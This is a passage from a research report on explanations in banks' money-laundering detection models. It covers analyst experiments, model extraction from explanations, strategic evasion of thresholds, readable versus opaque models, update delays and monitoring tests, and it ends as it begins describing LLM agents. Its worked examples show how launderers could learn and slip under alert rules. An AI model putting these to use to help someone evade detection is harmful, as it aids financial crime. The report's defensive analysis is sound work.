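| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, showing the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. But the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation were small enough that they could be due to chance. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, and adding explanations brought no measurable improvement. Random features did about as well as real explanations. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction. The 2022 times include a ten-minute allowance for each case passed to a senior colleague.

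The explanations made the analysts more confident, although they did not improve their decisions. The analysts reported being certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the increase for SHAP could be due to chance. Random and irrelevant features did not have this effect, so the analysts could apparently tell a sensible explanation from a bad one.

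Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any result in the table. The share of frauds caught is more relevant to a bank looking for launderers. In the 2022 experiment, analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, and each condition included only about 75 frauds, but a real drop of this size would be worrying.

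The design also makes small effects hard to interpret. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and they went through the conditions in sequence, so practice or boredom could have affected the later ones. They saw SHAP explanations first and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts had learned to ignore explanations, which could be why random features slowed them down less than SHAP did.

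In a larger trial that avoided some of these problems, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people make 3,735 decisions about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw one of the eight versions of SHAP, chosen at random, or sometimes no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three increased the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60%. Results on deletion, insertion and stability tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring.

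Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit. For the version that participants found clearest, the true effect could be anything between a small loss of accuracy and a rise from 80% to about 87%. The disappointing results are more believable because all three experiments involved staff of Feedzai, a software vendor that would have more to gain from showing that explanations work.

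### Whether explanations improve decisions

Studies outside finance have had mixed results on whether explanations improve people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a decision alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but made them no more accurate than the prediction alone had. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people agreed with an AI most often when it gave counterfactual explanations, which helps only when the AI is right. By contrast, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deception, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

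The difference may depend on whether an explanation directs people to something they would otherwise miss. The fraud analysts could see the whole transaction on their screens, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model was using the same signs as the analysts. Investigating a laundering alert can mean searching through months of payments between many accounts, so an explanation that picked out the few payments that mattered could save more time than a list of features saves a fraud analyst. It might also help investigators write the narrative in a suspicious activity report. The fraud analysts wanted something similar. They asked for context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanation to show the relevant data prominently.

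This is still only a reasonable hope, because these experiments did not test explanations on analysts reviewing laundering alerts. The existing evidence suggests that the kind of explanation banks already use, a short list of SHAP features beside a score, is more likely to raise an analyst's confidence than to improve the decision. Misplaced confidence is especially hard to correct in transaction monitoring because analysts seldom learn whether they were right.

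A bank could run its own trial by showing explanations on a random half of its alerts and mixing in old cases whose outcome it knows, such as accounts from which the police later seized money. It could then compare the share of known launderers that analysts recognised with and without explanations. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, the bank would need about 360 known launderers in each half, more than most banks are likely to have. Several banks could pool their cases, or a supervisor could organise the trial for them.

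## Whether explanations help launderers avoid detection

The Dutch Banking Association and Singapore's monetary authority both warn that explaining a model in too much detail could help people evade it. An explanation helps a launderer only if it reveals a feature the model relies on, and the launderer learns this and can easily change that feature without making the money less useful.

Launderers may know a good deal already, so what matters is how much an explanation adds. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, write this as

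Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures how well attack A succeeds, o is the model output the attacker sees, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries, meaning cases the attacker can submit. The two terms differ only in e, but many of the studies also changed other things, such as the attack method, so not all of the success they report is due to explanations.

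### How much an explanation reveals

Linear models, which are among the simplest, multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Some explanations give the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each feature rose slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals the whole model, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. SHAP reveals almost as much. If the features are independent, the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and x̄ᵢ its average, so anyone who knows the customer's values and the averages can usually work out the weights.

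More complex models take more queries, but explanations still help. For a neural network with one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues prove that roughly h log h gradient queries are enough under certain conditions, however many features the network uses. Without explanations, the number of queries rises with the number of features as well. Oksuz and colleagues collect results from experiments, including these:

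| What the attacker received | Model under attack | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Small image classifier | 10 | 95% accuracy, which took 1,000 queries without explanations |
| LIME or SHAP | Simple breast cancer model | 100 | A very similar copy |
| Counterfactuals | Model trained on census data | 1,000 | A copy that agreed with the model on about 93% of cases |
| Gradients | Larger image classifier | 2.5 million | 81% accuracy, which took 20 million queries without explanations |

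Results for tree models, which many banks use, are mixed. One attack rebuilt decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, but it needed each counterfactual to be the best available in its neighbourhood. Another attack, which used LIME and SHAP, needed larger and more varied background data when the trees were complex.

These attackers could usually choose their cases and get an explanation for each. A bank customer gets at most a letter with a few sentences about one account, usually after the bank has acted. A launderer with 20 accounts might collect 20 letters, far too few for most of these attacks, and the letters would not contain gradients or SHAP values.

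However, a launderer doesn't need to rebuild the model. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* analyses people who each receive a single counterfactual without knowing the rule or what anyone else was told. In this 2020 study, one counterfactual is enough to act on, so giving counterfactuals to customers under suspicion is risky. It is much safer to tell the schoolteacher that the bank couldn't establish where her $60,000 came from.

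### Who could learn what

The second step depends on who receives the explanation and on what else they can see.

| Who | What they could learn | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and other insiders | The reasons for many alerts, and which ones led to reports | Access controls and the risk of punishment |
| Software vendors | The features and general design of systems at several banks | Each bank's own thresholds and training data |
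| Customers whose accounts the bank closes | Some of the facts behind one decision | The ban on revealing reports |
| Readers of official documents | General warning signs and details of past failures | Little information about current models |
| People who see which payments or accounts a bank stops | A rough idea of what leads to action | Delays, and alerts that have no visible effect |

The ban on revealing reports of suspicious activity stops a launderer from getting the model's reasons in the most direct way, by asking the bank why it became suspicious. The bank may still discuss facts that don't reveal a report, but the launderer usually knows these already.

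Insiders see far more. OCBC's analysts can investigate about 100 possible money mules a week, so as a group they could see about 5,000 explanations a year, each based on the ten features that contributed most. An analyst who saw a fraction of them could tell a launderer which features come up most often. But explanations add little for a launderer whom insiders also help more directly. A corrupt analyst can close the launderer's alerts, and the bribed staff at TD Bank opened new accounts for launderers.

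Explanations pose a greater risk when the files containing them leave the bank. Oksuz and colleagues treat leaked, stolen or intercepted explanations as a separate route of attack, because limiting the number of queries does not stop it. A customer could also learn of the bank's suspicions from a leaked file. In one study they review, researchers worked out people's private data from their SHAP values, using commercial services from Google and Microsoft. A bank therefore has to protect an explanation as carefully as the customer data behind it.

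Some information is public even if a bank explains nothing. The official accounts of the TD Bank case give the exact amounts at which the bank's two Zelle rules raised alerts. The American examiners' manual states that banks should set their own cash thresholds differently from the legal one. Launderers who read these documents learn about weaknesses banks have had, but not how a particular bank's model works today.

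Outsiders can also learn about a model from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. A laundering network could similarly compare which of its accounts stay open, and it would learn more than a single customer could. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) summarises research in which some groups also see more scored examples than others. But a bank may report an account and leave it open, so an open account is weak evidence that the model found nothing.

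### When changing a feature is worth the cost

The third step is the subject of research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features once they know a rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players. The first, Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts people (f = 1) or rejects them (f = −1). The second, Contestant, sees the rule and can change features x into y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

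f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the first term by 2. A rejected contestant therefore makes a change only if it leads to acceptance at a cost below 2, and if several changes qualify, chooses the one with the lowest cost. A contestant the rule already accepts changes nothing.

For a launderer, acceptance means no alert goes off. Suppose avoiding an alert is worth $10,000, which corresponds to the 2 in the game. A bank flags accounts that pass on more than 80% of their incoming money within two days. Each percentage point of that money left in the account longer costs the launderer $400 in delay and risk. A launderer who would normally pass on 95% can get down to 80% for $6,000, which is worth paying. Even one who passes on everything would pay only $8,000, so if every launderer knew the rule, it would catch none of them.

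The bank can plan for this by flagging accounts above 55% instead. The launderer at 95% would now have to spend $16,000 to avoid an alert, and gives up trying. Anyone else who would normally pass on more than 80% also gives up, because getting down to 55% would cost them over $10,000. The new rule catches the launderers the old one was meant to catch, even though they know the new rule.

Making a rule robust to launderers who know it can mean flagging many more innocent customers. In the game, innocent customers between 55% and 80% also know the rule and adjust to it, but at a real bank they don't know they need to. If they make up 1% of the illustrative bank's million customers, the bank gets 10,000 false alerts on top of its existing 19,980.

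Some changes that help launderers avoid detection would also defeat their purpose, since the money still has to reach them. Hardt and colleagues give the similar example of a spammer who gets past a filter by removing the link to malware, which makes the message useless. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates of how hard features were to change were wrong.

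### When secrecy harms the party that keeps it

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone knows the rule. Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens when a firm keeps its rule secret and people guess it from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

f is the firm's rule and f̂ is people's guess at that rule. The first term is the firm's error rate when people respond to the guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive difference means that secrecy raises the firm's error rate.

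This can happen when a lender expects applicants to game its rule and raises its standard to compensate. Good applicants could meet the higher standard if they knew it, but many guess wrongly and the lender turns them down. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate if the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the error rate of the public rule. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 10% of people and secrecy changes the result for 25%. At most 10 of those 25 points can be corrections of old errors, so at least 15 are new errors, and the error rate rises by at least 5 points.

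The experiment used about 20,000 loan records from the American lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants. When each applicant had only a few examples to guess from, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it still reduced accuracy by about 4 points.

Banks may still have reason to keep their detection rules secret. In the model, everyone whose result depends on whether the rule is secret would pass under the public rule and fail under the secret one. Among loan applicants, these people include many good borrowers. But innocent bank customers mostly don't try to avoid alerts, so their results are the same either way. If none of them adapts, secrecy changes results only for launderers who would have avoided an alert had they known the rule. The price of opacity is then zero or negative, so secrecy can't hurt the bank and may help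 it.

Secrecy also has a drawback in laundering, because a bank that hides its rule doesn't know what launderers believe about it. This makes it harder to predict how they will adapt and to train a model accordingly. But research in this field often assumes that the people who respond to explanations deserve help. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), for example, looks for explanations that can't lead people to harm themselves by responding, and no bank would want to protect launderers in this way.

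### What people did when they learned a rule

No field study has shown that an explanation of a bank's model helped launderers avoid detection. The test at Spar Nord looked for leaked thresholds, not explanations, and the software agent in Chen and colleagues' simulation received only a model's scores. The best evidence on disclosure comes from fields other than money laundering.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested the effect of disclosing a prediction rule to people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them. For example, some could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. The experiment had 1,557 participants, according to an earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The researchers varied how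 much participants knew about the rule, and found that disclosing it made standard rules perform 23% worse.

They also tried rules that anticipated this. In a separate phase, they paid people to change particular behaviours, such as the number of calls they made, to learn how hard each was to change. In the simplest version of their model, someone shifts a behaviour by

change = β / c

where β is the weight that the rule gives the behaviour and c is the cost of changing it. If two behaviours have equal weights but one costs ten times as much to change, people shift it a tenth as far. Rules that took these costs into account performed only 9.3% worse when the researchers disclosed them.

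The experiment shows that people act on what they learn about a model, but 23% isn't an estimate of how much laundering a bank would miss. The participants were ordinary phone users playing for a few dollars, and they lost little when an attempt failed. A launderer has much more to gain but also risks losing the money. The participants also learned the details of the rule, whereas a customer would learn only the reasons for one decision.

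In Colombia, disclosing a scoring formula to officials was enough to lead to manipulation. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a score from 0 to 100 that the government used to decide which families could get subsidised health insurance. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. After municipal officials learned the formula, sometime after July 1997, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where an unusual share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of the families with these matching answers, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

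In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so cheaters had usually changed the answers and not the final score. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians used the scores to win votes. These officials knew the whole formula and the exact cut-off and had access to the data, so they could do far more than a launderer with a list of ten features. They are more like a bribed bank employee who knows the model and enters the customer's details.

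### Secrecy and defences that survive disclosure

Secrecy takes a bank little effort and slows launderers who learn by trial and error. As a precaution, Jensen and colleagues used made-up thresholds in their published simulations and withheld charts of Spar Nord's real transactions, even rescaled ones. But a secret can leak without the bank noticing. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn from results.

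A bank could look for a leak by checking whether customers' scores cluster just below the alert threshold, as scores did below the cut-off in Colombia, but this would be a weak check. Even if all 1,000 launderers at the illustrative bank kept their scores just below the threshold, they would be only 0.1% of its customers, and the Spar Nord test often missed structuring on that scale in simulations.

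A bank also cannot count on vaguer explanations to stop an attacker from copying its model. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, simple changes to the explanations altered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, counterfactuals with formal privacy protection reduced the attacker's advantage to almost nothing. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works everywhere and that a defence has to suit the way the attacker gets the explanation.

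A bank can rely less on secrecy if its model uses features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues show that when each unit of change in a feature takes a fixed amount of effort, a model can do as well as possible by weighting the features in proportion to that effort. A feature that takes no effort to change then gets no weight. In Kenya, people found incoming calls and messages harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to call or write. They also found it harder to change the variation in their call lengths than the average.

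The equivalent at a bank might be years of ordinary payments to and from established customers. Borrajo and colleagues similarly propose classifying a customer's whole sequence of actions and relationships instead of single transactions. A launderer who knew about such a model would have to build a convincing history in advance, or recruit a money mule who already had one. But young people and recent immigrants also lack a long history, so this defence could increase false alerts on them.

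A bank can keep the features that are easy to fake, because many launderers are careless and these features still help to catch them. The bank could also test its model without these features to estimate roughly how well it would detect launderers who know which features it uses.

Random review can also work after the bank discloses it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) analyses published rules that give each person a probability of acceptance instead of a definite result. In the earlier example, suppose the bank keeps its limit at 80% but also reviews a random 30% of accounts between 55% and 80%. Getting just below 80% now leaves a 30% chance of review, so it is worth $7,000 instead of $10,000. The launderer who passes on everything would no longer spend $8,000 to get there. The launderer at 95% would still spend $6,000, but might be reviewed anyway. The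 bank gets 3,000 extra false alerts, compared with 10,000 if it flagged every account above 55%. It could announce the 30% without revealing which accounts it will choose. Choosing at random from all customers would be much less efficient, because so few of them launder money.

A bank could also measure how much its own explanations would help a launderer. It could run a simulated attack like Chen and colleagues' twice, first with an attacker who sees only the model's scores and then with one who also sees the analysts' explanations. The difference in the model's recall between the two attacks would estimate Δ. If the difference was small, the bank would have little reason to withhold explanations from analysts or supervisors. If it was large, the bank should restrict who sees the explanations, but it should also fix the model, because a launderer could learn the same things from a leak or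 from watching which accounts the bank closes.

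## Whether explainability rules limit which models banks use and how fast they change them

Rules that require explanations could weaken detection even if launderers never see an explanation. A bank might choose a model that is easy to explain but catches fewer launderers. It might also take so long to document and approve an update that launderers have changed their methods before the update is in use.

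There is little direct evidence on whether explainability rules limit which models banks use. *Banks face explainability challenges for AML models*, a Risk.net article, reports that lenders feared early support for machine learning would reverse, but it doesn't show that any bank gave up a better model. According to Zhang and colleagues, boosted trees remain the dominant approach in banks' deployed anti-laundering systems. The demand for explanations has therefore not kept banks from using models that people can't interpret directly.

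### What a readable model costs in accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that models people can understand must be less accurate. Her claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, which is most of what a bank knows about its customers. On such data, she argues, boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. In one of her examples, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

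*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a proposal by Rudin to bar opaque models from decisions that deeply affect lives unless whoever wants to use one proves that no readable model is about as accurate. Few opaque models would be likely to meet this requirement.

Later comparisons partly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven readable additive models with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On classification tasks, the type of task a bank faces when deciding whether to flag a customer, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best, so a bank would have to try several. But the study compared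 readable methods only with each other, not with boosted trees.

Results from ordinary datasets can also mislead when the target is as rare as laundering. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. On Nahimana and Gaba's simulated transactions, logistic regression achieved 95% of the boosted trees' ROC-AUC (0.749 versus 0.790) but only a quarter of their PR-AUC (0.012 versus 0.047).

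The table compares their models when each flags the riskiest 5% of transactions. It also includes a simple rule based on large amounts and cross-border payments. That rule flagged more than twice as many transactions.

| | Simple rule | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 10.7% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Laundering caught | 31% | 27% | 21% | 34% |
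| Correct alerts per 1,000 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 8.1 |

Logistic regression, the readable model, beat the random forest here, although the forest is opaque and had a PR-AUC of 0.040. At a much stricter threshold, chosen to make about 90% of alerts correct, logistic regression caught 0.35% of the laundering and boosted trees caught 3.8%. How much detection a bank loses by using a readable model therefore depends on how many alerts it can review, and the loss is greatest for a bank that can review very few. Replacing the rule with logistic regression almost doubled the number of correct alerts per 1,000, and switching from logistic regression to boosted trees added about another quarter.

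Logistic regression is also a weak representative of readable models, because it can't learn that two facts are suspicious only in combination. An Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model that can find such pairs and add a term for each. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) describes this type of model as roughly matching the accuracy of random forests and XGBoost. Nahimana and Gaba didn't test one, and including it might have narrowed the gap in their results.

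Payment networks are harder to handle with a readable model. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) gives each account a score between −1 and 1 for how closely the payments around it resemble smurfing through intermediaries. An analyst can check the score against the payments. On one of IBM's AMLWorld datasets, a single decision tree built on these scores had a PR-AUC of 4.7%, compared with 41.7% for a graph network. In this test, an account counted as a launderer's if more than 10% of its transactions were illicit.

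Most of that gap may come from the graph network's extra information rather than from readability. The network also used the amounts, currencies and number of banks involved, and when it had only the number of each account's connections, its PR-AUC fell to 1.4%. Nobody gave the same extra information to a readable model. For scatter-gather schemes, the decision tree did better than the network with all its information, at 32% compared with 26%. On a larger dataset, however, the tree's PR-AUC was close to zero and the network's was 32%. The readable score also no longer detected laundering reliably in a simulation of what a single bank can see, which was on average 7% of the relevant surroundings of its customers' accounts.

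Rudin's argument is a good reason for a bank to build a readable model and compare it with the opaque one on its own cases, but not to assume that the readable one will catch as much laundering.

### Whether readable models are easier to evade

A readable model is easier for launderers to learn, but an opaque one may rely just as heavily on features that are easy to change. In *More Is Never Less*, a study of malware detection, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out that linear models and simple neural networks both begin by adding up evidence, so an attacker can add harmless content until it outweighs the signs of malice. In one earlier attack they cite, extra content in malicious PDF files reduced a detector's typical score from nearly 100% to about 33%.

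A monotone constraint prevents this. It forces the model never to lower a score when a warning sign becomes stronger:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other features stay the same, then F(x′) ≥ F(x)

Harmless features can't lower the score either, so the model ignores them or leaves them out.

Suppose a scorecard adds 45 points for passing money on quickly and 35 for having many new counterparties, subtracts 5 for each regular household bill, and raises an alert at 50. A launderer with both warning signs scores 80, but seven regular bills lower the score to 45 and prevent the alert. On a monotone scorecard, the bills don't lower the score, so the launderer still scores 80. But an honest market trader with both warning signs and eight genuine bills also scores 80, instead of 40 on the original scorecard. Launderers can no longer use bills to avoid an alert, but the bank now gets a false alert about the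 trader.

How much accuracy a laundering model would lose by being monotone is unknown, and the loss varies a lot in other fields. An earlier monotone malware detector cited by Herzog and colleagues lost about 13% of its detection rate. Their own design avoids most of this loss by keeping the strongest evidence of each kind instead of adding everything up, and none of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded it. For predicting high-ozone days, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.874 for a fully monotone model and 0.878 for the best model, which left one of 72 features unconstrained. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) found almost no loss on unaltered images and better accuracy on altered ones.

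The protection is also narrower for laundering than for malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that a monotone model is robust when attackers can only increase its features. Malware writers are mostly limited in this way, because removing code may break the program. Launderers can reduce many warning signs, for example by making smaller deposits or leaving money in an account for longer.

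Adding innocent activity can lower a feature that is a proportion. An account that receives $20,000 and passes on $19,000 has passed on 95%. If another $20,000 of ordinary income arrives and stays there, the proportion falls to 47.5%, but the amount passed on is still $19,000. The extra income could therefore lower the score from a monotone model that uses the proportion, but not from one that uses the amount.

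A bank would therefore need other defences as well. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone models were the hardest to evade by inserting content, but that models trained against both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attackers. A bank could also train a model, as in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), so that changes to the features that are cheapest to manipulate can't reverse a confident detection.

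Monotone constraints make a model easier to explain because an analyst knows that more cash never lowers a customer's risk score. The Dutch Banking Association mentions that developers can enforce these constraints, and relies on monotonicity when it links features to particular laundering risks. But it also considers signs of trustworthy behaviour useful, such as payments to government agencies. Launderers can pay taxes too, so a bank should lower a customer's risk score only for behaviour that is hard to imitate.

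### What a slow update costs

When analysts notice that launderers are using a new kind of transfer, developers first need examples of it, and Nahimana and Gaba note that confirmed reports can arrive months after the event. The developers then build features, train the model and test it on cases it hasn't seen. Independent validators examine its design, assumptions and results, and someone documents the choices and the reasons for the threshold. The people responsible for the model approve it, and the bank releases it, sometimes after running it alongside the old one.

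Banks publish very little about how long validation takes, and the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 sets no timetable for it. The available figures concern how often banks should update their models. The Dutch Banking Association suggests retraining about once a year even if nothing seems wrong. *ChequeMark* (2026) proposes a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits that would be retrained on 12 months of labelled data once the relevant people had approved the retraining.

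A simple calculation shows what a delay could cost. Let R₀ be the recall of a model on the day its training data end, k the recall it loses each month, d the months before its release, and T the months until the next model replaces it. The model is d months old when the bank starts using it and d + T months old when the bank stops, so

average recall = R₀ − k(d + T/2)

The table uses the illustrative bank with 1,000 launderers, a starting recall of 70% and a new model every 12 months.

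| Recall lost per month | Average recall, six-month delay | Average recall, one-month delay | Extra launderers missed with the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 67.6% | 68.6% | 10 |
| 1 point | 58% | 63% | 50 |
| 3 points | 34% | 49% | 150 |

Delaying a model's release by a month raises its average age while in use by a month, whereas adding a month between updates raises it by only half a month. A bank worried about launderers adapting would therefore gain more from taking three months off its approval time than from taking three months off the interval between updates.

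Nobody knows which row is realistic. When Nahimana and Gaba divided their test period into three equal parts, the boosted trees' PR-AUC declined slowly, from 0.048 to 0.046 to 0.045. But the simulated launderers weren't trying to avoid the model. Real launderers might keep the same methods for a year, then change them quickly once their accounts started closing.

Explainability rules are responsible for only part of the delay. Even without them, a bank would have to collect cases, test the model and get approval, and software can quickly produce SHAP values for a tree model. Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it tells those affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The Dutch Banking Association advises agreeing in advance on what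 evidence would justify a new model, and doesn't consider a parallel run necessary by default. It also says a new model doesn't have to find every case the old system found, because almost no improvement could pass that test.

Banks can sometimes fix a detection system without replacing the model. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) points out that a model can keep ranking cases well while its alert threshold becomes unsuitable as conditions change. A bank that put threshold changes through the same process as model changes would needlessly delay the easier fix.

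Faster updates aren't always better, either. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a study of models that forecast cryptocurrency markets, compared each newly trained model with the current one on data that arrived after training, and replaced the current one only if the evidence favoured the new one. Over 48 weeks, this avoided 414 of 528 proposed changes and gave better forecasts than routine replacement. However, crypto forecasts can be checked soon after they are made, while a bank may wait months to learn whether its model was right, or never find out.

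Validation can also make up for its delay by catching mistakes. In the middle row of the table, the extra five months lower recall by 5 points. If a quarter of unvalidated updates contained an error that would lower recall by 20 points for the year, catching those errors would prevent an average loss of 5 points, offsetting the delay.

### Why a bank might keep its old rules

SR 26-2 gives American banks a reason to choose simple fixed rules over models, because such rules fall outside its definition of a model. A bank that sets a round-number cash limit has less to validate than one that adopts logistic regression, even though logistic regression is readable and did better in the comparison above. A round-number limit is also the easiest kind for launderers to discover.

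It is unclear how strong this incentive is. Large banks, which the guidance mainly concerns, have adopted machine learning despite the extra work. Fixed rules need little explanation, but banks don't necessarily repair them faster. TD Bank, for example, left several cash rules switched off for about 11 years.

### What explanations help developers find

Explanations can improve detection by showing developers what is wrong with a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. The developers improved performance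 much more by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and processing the data again.

A common error of this kind is a leaked label, a feature that contains the answer. For example, a bank's records might include the date the compliance team last contacted a customer, which it usually does after an alert. A model trained on this field would score very well in tests on past cases but be of little use on new customers, because nobody has contacted them yet. If an explanation ranked the field highest, a developer would probably notice the error.

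Explanations can also show that a model depends on things launderers control. In Nahimana and Gaba's boosted-tree model, the most important features included the amount, the hour and the day of the week. Launderers can choose all three, and changing the time of a payment usually costs them nothing. Removing the features based on time lowered the model's PR-AUC from 0.047 to 0.039. A bank can make the same comparison only if it knows which features its model relies on.

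If a model's performance drops, developers can compare each feature's average contribution before and after the drop. A sudden change in one feature's contribution may lead them to a broken data feed within hours, when they might otherwise have rebuilt the whole model. Explanations help less with missed launderers. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a missed case scores too low for its explanation to show what kind of laundering was involved, so an analyst has to work that out. Rudin adds that a developer who uses a separate method to explain an opaque model has to troubleshoot both the model and the method.

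### Tests that don't depend on explanations

A bank can directly test whether its monitoring still works by investigating customers whose scores fall below the alert threshold. Random samples of all such customers contain almost nobody suspicious, so the Dutch Banking Association suggests investigating those just below the threshold and extrapolating from the results.

Suppose the illustrative bank sorts its unflagged customers into groups of 20,000 by score. Analysts investigate samples from the top two groups and conclude that 0.6% of customers in the first and 0.3% in the second launder money. A sample of 1,000 from the top group would contain six launderers on average, 20 times as many as a random sample of the same size from all unflagged customers. If the bank assumes that the share keeps halving from group to group, it will estimate that it has missed about 240 launderers (120 + 60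 + 30 and so on). The true number is 300, because the estimate leaves out launderers with very low scores, who matter most if launderers are adapting.

A challenger model can find some of the launderers the current model misses. The bank runs this second model on the same customers without acting on its scores, and analysts check a sample of the cases where the two models' results differ. If each model flags 20,680 customers and 16,000 of those are the same, each flags 4,680 that the other does not. Suppose 3% of the customers flagged only by the challenger are launderers, compared with 1% of those flagged only by the current model. Switching to the challenger would then catch about 140 new launderers and lose about 47. The challenger should use different features or training cases, because a second model trained on the same past reports would miss many of the same launderers.

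Planting test cases is the only one of these methods in which the bank knows the right answer. Developers insert artificial laundering into a copy of the bank's transactions and count how much of it the model flags. The result depends on how they insert it. In tests of GARG-AML, a decision tree had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on schemes that were unconnected to the rest of the network, 0.94 when new intermediaries linked existing accounts, and only 0.74 when existing accounts played every role. A bank that plants only isolated schemes will overestimate how well its model detects laundering.

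Drift monitoring is cheaper because it needs no investigations. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) treats it as a continuous part of validation. A common measure is the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of customers in each band of scores at two times:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the earlier share in band i and aᵢ is the later one. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the index exceeds 0.1. The index helps find broken data or changes in ordinary customers' habits, but launderers are too few to affect it much. In the earlier example, where recall fell from 70% to 35%, the share of customers above the alert threshold fell only from 2.068% to 2.033%. With one band on each side of the threshold, the index would be about 0.000006.

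A more sensitive test would not solve this. *ChequeMark* suggests considering retraining when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an important feature gives p < 0.01. With a million customers in each period, a gap of about 0.23 percentage points between the two distributions would meet that threshold. Holidays and pay rises would trigger the test constantly, and the bank would still not know whether launderers had changed their methods.

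The planted cases can also shorten the delay before a release. Once a bank has a good set, with altered copies of each scheme, it can test every new version of the model on it and give validators the results on the first day. The bank should hide some cases from the developers and replace them regularly, or the model may improve only on the test.

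## Language models that investigate alerts

Some banks now use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do part of the analyst's work. They run the models as agents, which can search the bank's records or the web several times before answering. An agent usually starts after a rule or a detection model has raised an alert, and checks whether the customer's activity has an innocent explanation.

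### From alert to draft report

*AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on real cases of laundering through cryptocurrencies, describes how such an investigation proceeds. In each round t, the agent chooses an action and adds the result to its history:

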